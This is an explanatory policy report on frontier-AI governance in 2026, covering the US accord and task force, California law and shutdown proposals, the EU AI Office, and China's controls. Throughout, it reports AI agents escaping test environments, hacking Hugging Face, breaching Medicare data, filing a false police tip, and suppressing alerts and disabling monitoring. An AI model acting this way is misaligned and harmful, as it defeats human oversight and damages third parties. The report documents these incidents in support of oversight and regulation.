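Governments can draw on experts they do not employ. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, proposes using existing laboratories. Sandia National Laboratories and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute already have expertise in testing frontier AI and could help decide which dangers to measure. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

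Government can also borrow staff. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, a Senate bill summarized on congress.wiki (2026), would extend NIST's special authority to hire technical experts through 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside the government. Fellows could bring knowledge of the latest training methods, which permanent officials would struggle to keep up with. But fellows who came from a frontier developer and planned to return would be examining a future employer or one of its rivals.

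Private evaluators are another option. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found serious weaknesses when they reviewed OpenAI's internal system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build an industry of such firms, with official certification for those that meet its standards. Other national institutes and independent evaluators, including in the United States, already use UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, so new firms could build on it.

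Some tests still need government expertise. When Microsoft signed its agreements, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, argued that testing for national security risks requires expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI and the agencies they work with. For example, a private firm may not know which details would help someone build a chemical weapon, because that knowledge is classified.

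Private firms also depend on developers for access, and often for income. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to have a licensed auditor overseen by CAISI, but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Outside auditors would have a more secure position than they do when they rely on developers' invitations. But CAISI would still need enough experts of its own to recognize a bad audit, and someone in government would have to decide what to do when a company rejected sound recommendations.

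## The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In October 2023, President Biden imposed a duty to report large training runs. President Trump revoked it almost 15 months later. Trump's AI Action Plan, published later in 2025, applied mainly to government bodies, not companies, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no federal rule on frontier AI required OpenAI to report the attack.

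OpenAI and Anthropic both called for federal rules in 2026, but Trump gave them a voluntary accord and a task force. Because he turned down powers that the companies had offered, this is a good test of how willing the US government is to make decisions about frontier AI.

### What the companies asked for

The most detailed request was OpenAI's plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2. Altman met congressional leaders that week, and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan were circulating a draft of the Great American AI Act, as Khan noted in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

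OpenAI wanted Congress to make large developers assess severe risks, protect unreleased weights from theft, and hire an independent auditor every year. The law would also protect employees who report dangers. Once CAISI had enough experts and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response to them. But the company would still decide whether to release the model.

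CAISI would also have to meet a fixed deadline. If it ran out of time for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty, and with CAISI's present budget that might happen often. The duty to report incidents would cover "deployed models", but the main model in the Hugging Face attack had not been released. OpenAI did propose that certified outside assessors regularly examine powerful models used inside companies, a setting closer to the one where the 2026 break-ins began.

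OpenAI stood to gain from such a law because it would override state laws on the same risks. Even so, the company was asking for more supervision than it had. It wrote that "the world needs more than voluntary commitments" and that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes.

Dario Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned of losing control over AI and called for slower development of new models, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists his three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.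 Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than a government tester who receives a model shortly before its release. But the company could still end the arrangement.

Companies can't easily take the other two steps alone. Rivals who agree to slow down may violate antitrust law, and OpenAI had already asked for "legal certainty" that developers could collaborate on safety. Cooperation with China is a matter for governments. So Amodei needed Trump's help with most of what he proposed.

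### The accord of September 29

Seventeen days after the essay appeared, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers OpenAI and Anthropic rely on, did not sign. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as far as the law allows.

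The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
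- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive reports from the internal and outside reviewers and see that the company acts on them.

The companies will also meet to set common standards. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The first layer suits the events of the summer well because it covers training as well as finished products, so it applies to unreleased models like the one behind the July attack. The second layer might have helped when agents escaped at OpenAI in May, but only if the internal team had the authority to stop tests that executives wanted to finish on time.

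The fourth layer changes little at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards already have safety committees. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, a power the accord does not require. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", but any safety committee at Meta would consist of directors he can vote out.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord sets up neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass by quite different standards. None of the four layers requires a company to send an auditor's findings to the government or to stop work when the auditor finds a serious flaw. The layers also don't address the pace of development, which was Amodei's main concern.

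| | Biden's order of 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Yes | Yes | No |
| What developers must report to the government | Training plans, protection of weights, safety test results | Incidents with deployed models, progress toward automated AI research | Nothing |
| Government tests before release | Not required | Required once CAISI is ready | Not required |
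| Outside audit | Not required | Every year | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses |
| Government can block a release | No | No | No |

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, because it creates no legal duty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump calls it "morally binding". If a company skipped its audit, the government could criticize it publicly but could not fine it for breaking the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, can sue companies over deceptive claims, so a company might face a case if it lied about passing an audit, but not if it openly withdrew from the accord.

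Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh on the first layer, which is more specific about hacking than most corporate pledges. But the accord is not binding, although the companies had asked for rules that would bind their rivals as well as themselves.

### Who runs the task force

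Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its chair is Jay Clayton, who had run the SEC during Trump's first term and had become director of national intelligence two months before the announcement. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Hindustan Times, citing media reports, said the charter names three vice chairs: FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government.

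Hegseth had already shut Anthropic out of military work on the basis of Michael's memo, and Wiles and Sacks were among those who competed to influence Trump over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The task force therefore has members who know the industry and are willing to act, but some of them have also been parties to its disputes.

### What the task force is doing

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump. That period began when the members adopted their charter at their first official meeting on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That would make the deadline February 12, 2027, rather than February 1, which is 120 days after the announcement.

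The report is to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force is also looking at dangers to banks, power plants, farms and the water supply. At its first meeting it commissioned a separate study from the president's science advisers, part of which deals with "model control and accountability". The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

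Its most practical work is on incident reporting. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the accord. The charter also raises the question of whether developers should have a legal duty to report.

A working system could shorten delays like OpenAI's in reporting the Medicare breach. The Pentagon has security experts who could recognize a serious warning. But people report problems more readily to someone they trust, and in December Anthropic was still fighting in court over the designation that Michael had justified. The company may hesitate to tell him more than it has to.

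The task force has no publicly known budget, and it cannot impose legal duties on companies by itself. It is supposed to consider how the government could respond better using "existing authorities", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Its members can still use the powers of their own agencies. For example, Ferguson can have the FTC investigate a company, and Hegseth can decide what the Pentagon buys.

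Trump could probably also restore a reporting duty without Congress, since Biden created his under the Defense Production Act. He would have to defend the legal basis if a company sued, but no court struck down Biden's rule while it was in force. Mandatory reporting therefore depends mainly on whether Trump is willing to order it.

### Self-regulation with the government watching

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, defends a version of self-regulation in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organization that would set safety standards and rules for responding to incidents. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokerage firms and that Clayton oversaw when he ran the SEC.

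There are good reasons to try this. The companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models and could revise a testing standard within weeks, while Congress may take years to amend a law. Companies might also be more open with officials who are not looking for violations to punish. MeriTalk reported Clayton's view that "candid and comprehensive" dialogue would keep the government informed without holding developers back.

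However, Nguyen writes that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety, choose what to measure and judge the results. He thinks the companies would concentrate on whether AI can improve itself, how dangerous its abilities are in fields such as hacking and biology, and how well they can control it. Intelligence agencies might worry more about a model that could work out classified information, and civil society groups about one that leaks personal data.

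He would therefore admit other members, including government laboratories, public-interest groups, and banks and health companies that use frontier AI. If the AI companies ignored their advice, these members could say so publicly or appeal to an official chosen by the task force. Foreign bodies such as UK AISI could also take part.

The comparison with FINRA also supports the critics' case. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and the SEC must approve its rules. An AI organization founded on the accord would have none of this legal backing. FINRA also has thousands of members, so a few firms cannot easily control it, whereas the new organization would start with six, several of them direct competitors.

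Democrats in Congress objected to the task force for similar reasons. Trahan told CNN that it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would lead to concrete protections or only good publicity.

Wiblin's criticism is that developers need to slow down while their models are around human level, so they have time to test the models' character and check their work. He notes that the companies themselves are asking for this time. A self-regulatory organization could give it to them only if every leading developer joined and kept its word, including those that thought they could win the race. Open standards for audits are much easier to agree on, because each company gives up far less by adopting them.

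Self-regulation might therefore work reasonably well for sharing information about incidents, which the companies already do to some extent. It is less suited to stopping a profitable project. A standard written by the companies would have given no power to the OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring before July.

### Mixed signals from Washington

Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them. On September 26 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A few weeks earlier he had sounded stricter, saying the government would watch the industry closely "through the Department of Justice".

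Clayton uses tougher language. He said on October 17 that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that it is requiring developers to address any harms. But at that point the government had no federal law to enforce that required a developer to report an escaped agent or repair the damage. Clayton's other statements are closer to Trump's. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

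An FTC official confirmed on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The FTC has legal powers, and its inquiry could force companies to hand over internal documents. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it was not a response to the break-ins. Ferguson, who heads the FTC, is now helping to run a task force that builds on the same companies' voluntary promises.

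Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). This is some progress toward Amodei's third step, but American officials can warn Beijing about a rogue agent only if the company that built it has warned them.

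These signals fit how the administration acted in June, when it restricted Claude Fable 5 and held up GPT-5.6. Trump is quite willing to intervene in particular cases but has been much less willing to accept standing rules, which would tell companies in advance what they must do and limit what he could demand of them. The government may therefore leave a developer's dangerous test alone and then stop a release without giving detailed reasons.

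Voters seem to want more. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Support for rules in general doesn't show which rules people would accept, or whether they would change their vote over them. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the backlash against Republicans in the November elections.

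### The arithmetic of the new Congress

Those elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 3, 2027. They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) puts their House total at 260 of 435, against 173 for Republicans. The last two House seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on December 12. According to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, Republicans are favored to win both, which would bring them to 175.

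A bill needs 218 votes in the House if every member votes. In the Senate, opponents can block a final vote on most bills unless 60 senators agree to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. The table assumes that every member votes, that all Democrats support the bill, and that Republicans win both runoffs.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed | Share of Republicans |
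|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

House Democrats could lose the votes of 42 of their own members and still pass a bill. The Senate is harder, but Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach for a bill on AI. He names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push to act. If all three joined the Democrats, the bill would need one more vote to reach 60.

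The veto is a much bigger obstacle. Overriding it would require one in four Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans to defy a president of their own party. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes at the current level of concern. Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026) reports that Trump said after the election, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us," but added that he was open to working with Democrats on good ideas.

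Narrower measures could attract more Republicans. Wiblin suggests a requirement to protect model weights from theft by China, and he thinks nobody in Congress would oppose this in principle. He is less sure about whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports to Congress, and "kill switches" for shutting models down, but sees signs that these might also win more than two-thirds of the votes. The Senate can also question or reject Trump's nominees for AI-related posts.

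Congress doesn't need Trump's signature to investigate. A committee can call executives to testify under oath about which models they are training, how much computing power they use, and whether they have kept embarrassing safety tests secret. Governments have lacked this kind of information throughout 2026, and hearings could supply some of it within months.

AI will compete with other priorities for the committees' time. Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days on living costs, Medicaid and health insurance tax credits, and to use their subpoena powers to investigate how Trump and his family have grown richer in office, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. The task force's recommendations are due in the middle of those 100 days. If they include mandatory reporting, Trump and the Democrats could enact it together without a veto fight.

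Wiblin guesses that Congress will overcome Trump's opposition to stronger rules only after another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. Legislators might then be angry enough to obstruct the companies just for the sake of it, and many of those voting would know little about AI. He wants people who understand AI to draft good bills now, while they have time to think them through.

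## Binding rules in California, the European Union and China

Companies can ignore the White House accord without breaking the law, but California, the European Union and China have rules that developers must obey. By the end of 2026, all three governments had used legal powers against developers, though none is publicly known to have stopped a training run. California can sue a company for breaking safety rules the company itself has published. The EU can order a model off its market. China can keep a chatbot from the public and bar the people who built it from leaving the country.

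### What California already requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's main law on frontier AI, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed the stricter SB 1047. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer chooses what to promise in its framework, and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

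Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent threat, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the committee's 2025 analysis. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Officials see only what each company concluded about itself. The California Legislature exempted the summaries from public records requests, so officials may learn about an unreleased model that voters never hear about.

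Even so, SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single event. A loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack hurt nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, considers the gap a mistake.

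The Midas Project, a watchdog group, thinks OpenAI may have broken the law in another way. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its new Astra models. If the group is right, the state could enforce OpenAI's own commitment.

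OpenAI has since asked for a stricter SB 53 that would require developers to monitor models, during both training and testing, for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would have applied to the tests that went wrong in the summer.

### Auditors, but no duty to hire one

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether an AI system's controls comply with California law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations."

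The rules on independence are fairly strict. An auditor may not review its own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. But Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Developers have an incentive to get one because it can reduce their liability if their AI causes harm. Nine days after the signing, Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

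Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The 12-month rule doesn't address that pressure, and it shrinks the already small group of people who know how to examine a frontier model.

### The proposals of November 18

Newsom's executive order also asked four outside experts to advise on stronger laws. One of them, the Stanford professor Rob Reich, had been a senior adviser to the American testing institute that became CAISI. California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives more of the detail.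 None of this is law yet:

- The state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed independent evaluators would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- State officials could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could limit it.

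The shutdown power is meant for cases where danger is imminent and the company has not acted. Developers would have to plan with their cloud suppliers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access if ordered to. Evaluators would test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. An order would stay in force while the company challenged it in court, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The report concedes that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to switch off.

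This power would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after it ended. Evaluators with full access to the company might have warned the state earlier.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12, so a 48-hour deadline that covered such breaches would have required a report by August 14, almost four weeks before the company wrote to Australia. Anthropic took nine days to report its model's false police tip, which is within the current 15-day limit but far longer than 48 hours. SB 53 excludes most incidents in which nobody is hurt, so widening the definition of a reportable incident matters as much as shortening the deadline. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the plan would require companies to report any loss of control, whether or not it caused harm.

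The limit on automated research goes furthest, because it would let a government intervene in development itself. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. But because the cap applies to a share, a company held to 20% could still double its automated research by doubling its total computing power. Wiblin also warns that companies could relabel the work. Using an agent to rewrite training software might count as ordinary programming unless the law defines AI research carefully.

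### Whether the proposals could become law in time

The legislature returns on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office in January. He has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Wiblin noticed that Becerra, when he welcomed the report, also mentioned standards and independent verification but not the cap on automated research.

By default, a law that California passes in 2027 takes effect in January 2028. Legislators can make a bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each, but nearly all of them would need to vote for the bill. The governor could instead call a special session, where a simple majority is enough and laws take effect about three months after the session ends. If a special session ended in March 2027, its laws would take effect around the end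 of June.

Even that seems late to Wiblin, who campaigns for the plan and thinks AI systems could begin to do essentially all the work of building their successors by next summer. The evidence for such an early date is weak. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that AI's gains in research were growing but still too small to sustain themselves. But the state needs time to hire people, so if it waits for clearer evidence, it could have a law without the staff to apply it.

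California has no agency devoted to frontier AI. The emergency office receives reports, the Government Operations Agency will register auditors, and the attorney general files lawsuits. Attorney General Rob Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its AI expertise, according to The Criterion AI. It is unclear how many people in these three offices work on frontier models. Wiblin expects dozens of new state jobs if the legislation advances, and says the legislature must fund them in the coming budget.

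The state also has a financial reason to hesitate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), California AI companies attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. That money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

Anthropic said the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in January and is now the company's chief global affairs officer, made the statement. Developers could still challenge a law in court. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, regulates conduct outside California, or lets officials shut down a model without due process. The last argument would be strongest against an order that stayed in force during an appeal, since a company might lose weeks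 of revenue before a judge found the order unjustified.

### The attorney general's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. On November 16, he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation under laws much older than SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices.

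The complaint accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested models under strict controls while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstruction, saying the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If that is true, Bonta has not received the documents he needed through the access OpenAI promised him when it restructured.

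OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the organizations it had notified. Similar incidents at Google, Meta and Anthropic support part of this defense, but they are irrelevant to whether OpenAI misled the public about its own tests. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

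Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reported that Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as a violation, the total would be $200,000, or about two minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its November rate. The court could find many more violations, for example by counting each customer the company misled.

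The other demands could cost OpenAI far more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI monitor its models, test them in secure environments, and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Such an order would control the testing of unreleased models more closely than anything federal officials imposed in 2026. It would also be hard to supervise. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A judge would need technical experts to tell whether the company had fixed this.

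### Could Washington override California?

Congress can override state laws with a federal one, a power called preemption. A 2025 bill would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. California Attorney General Bonta repeatedly wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban from the bill.

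In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. This is harder while no federal statute covers frontier AI.

Congress could still pass such a statute, as OpenAI proposed in June. Wiblin reports that preemption is "basically off the table" before the new Congress meets, and he expects it to struggle afterward because voters have turned against AI. A bill that combined strong federal rules with an override might attract more support. Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's plan or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Under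 a federal floor, states could pass stricter rules but not weaker ones.

Other US states matter less than California because fewer frontier developers work there. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups.

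### What the European AI Office can order

The AI Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models in Europe. The AI Act requires those with the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks, including hacking, help with biological weapons, and AI that escapes human control. The office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect.

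The office can escalate in steps, first asking a company for documents and information. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model, and the company must give it access, which may include the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

Fines for providers of these models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. On annual turnover of $50 billion, OpenAI's maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A large developer could afford that, but losing the European market would reduce its revenue for much longer. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than big fines in the first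 year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

*Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, in the Financial Express, reported that the EU added 38 people to the office in the summer. The Commission had counted more than 125 staff there in 2025. Many of them work on policy, copyright or support for European companies, and far fewer can test a frontier model. The office can also consult a panel of independent scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

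Legal powers do not give a regulator the means to test models. By May 2026, before its new powers applied, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access, while UK AISI, which has no legal powers, had already tested it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described regulators as dependent on what companies volunteered. The Commission can now demand access, but in September it was still building its own secure environments for examining the most advanced models.

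### The first European requests

The office used its new powers within a month. On August 29, it sent its first formal information requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes as legally binding. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined.

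OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about the break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Australia, however, did not learn of the Medicare breach for months. The prospect of enforcement may have made the companies more forthcoming with the Commission, but they were about to publish these incidents anyway.

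In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' behavior. The questions covered the same three subjects as the Commission's August requests. The Commission had not named the recipients of those requests, so the two sets of questions may be the same. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. By mid-October it had announced no violation or penalty.

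### Models used only inside an American company

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. The law's introductory text also excludes models used only for a company's internal processes, if they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A model that a San Francisco company uses only to design the next model fits that description quite well.

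A Commission official claimed slightly wider authority in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. He said the EU will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale, and no court has decided the question.

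Even on the Commission's reading, the EU could act only after a model had escaped. It would have no say over a company that kept its best model for internal use, contained it well, and used it to pull ahead of its rivals. Cotra and Davidson worry about this situation.

The Commission does have some indirect influence. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted detailed commitments on risk and incident reporting, and they sell other models in Europe that its AI Office can investigate. The office also opened an anonymous channel for people who work with the developers. An engineer in California could use it to warn the office about a dangerous model that is not for sale, though officials might lack the authority to act on the warning.

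A company can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce a fine. This protects developers from arbitrary treatment, but a dispute over an escaped model could continue after the model is no longer at the frontier.

### How China controls what AI says

China regulates AI's political content more strictly than California or the EU. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet. By the end of 2024, it had accepted filings for 302 generative AI services.

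A standards committee set out the tests in 2024. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. It also draws at least 300 questions that the model should not answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The committee listed 31 risks to test for, beginning with content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". The others include discrimination, violations of privacy and unreliable answers. Passing these tests does not show that an agent will stay inside its sandbox.

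China's filing system shows that the state controls what the public can use and read, but not that anyone in government checks models for catastrophic risk. The standards committee's safety framework discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary. The 2023 rules exempt organizations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, much as in Europe.

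Recent enforcement seems to have been about data. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), citing Gizmodo, reports that in September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was examining the developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion that they had passed users' requests to Claude. The regulator was concerned about information reaching an American company, and there is no sign that it was investigating how dangerous the developers' own models are.

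### Control over researchers, owners and money

Beijing has more direct control over the people who build AI. Since early 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, have needed official approval to travel abroad. Bloomberg reported this from anonymous sources, and The Straits Times carried the report as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The government decides whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank. It had long placed the same limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but seldom on people at private companies.

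In September, Bloomberg's sources said that the rules now also covered the spouses and children of some executives. The published law is narrower. Since September 15, it has allowed officials to stop citizens who violate export or technology controls from leaving the country if the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). The number of researchers who need permission is unknown.

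These restrictions would weaken one of the checks that worked at OpenAI, where employees could threaten to join Microsoft. A Chinese researcher who cannot leave the country has fewer employers to choose from. The restrictions may also backfire, since ambitious engineers could emigrate early in their careers, before the state considers them important.

Manus, an AI company that began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, shows how far Beijing will go to keep technology. After Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, the Chinese government demanded that Meta undo the purchase. Although the company had moved abroad, the authorities could still stop two of its founders from leaving China while they investigated, the Financial Times reported.

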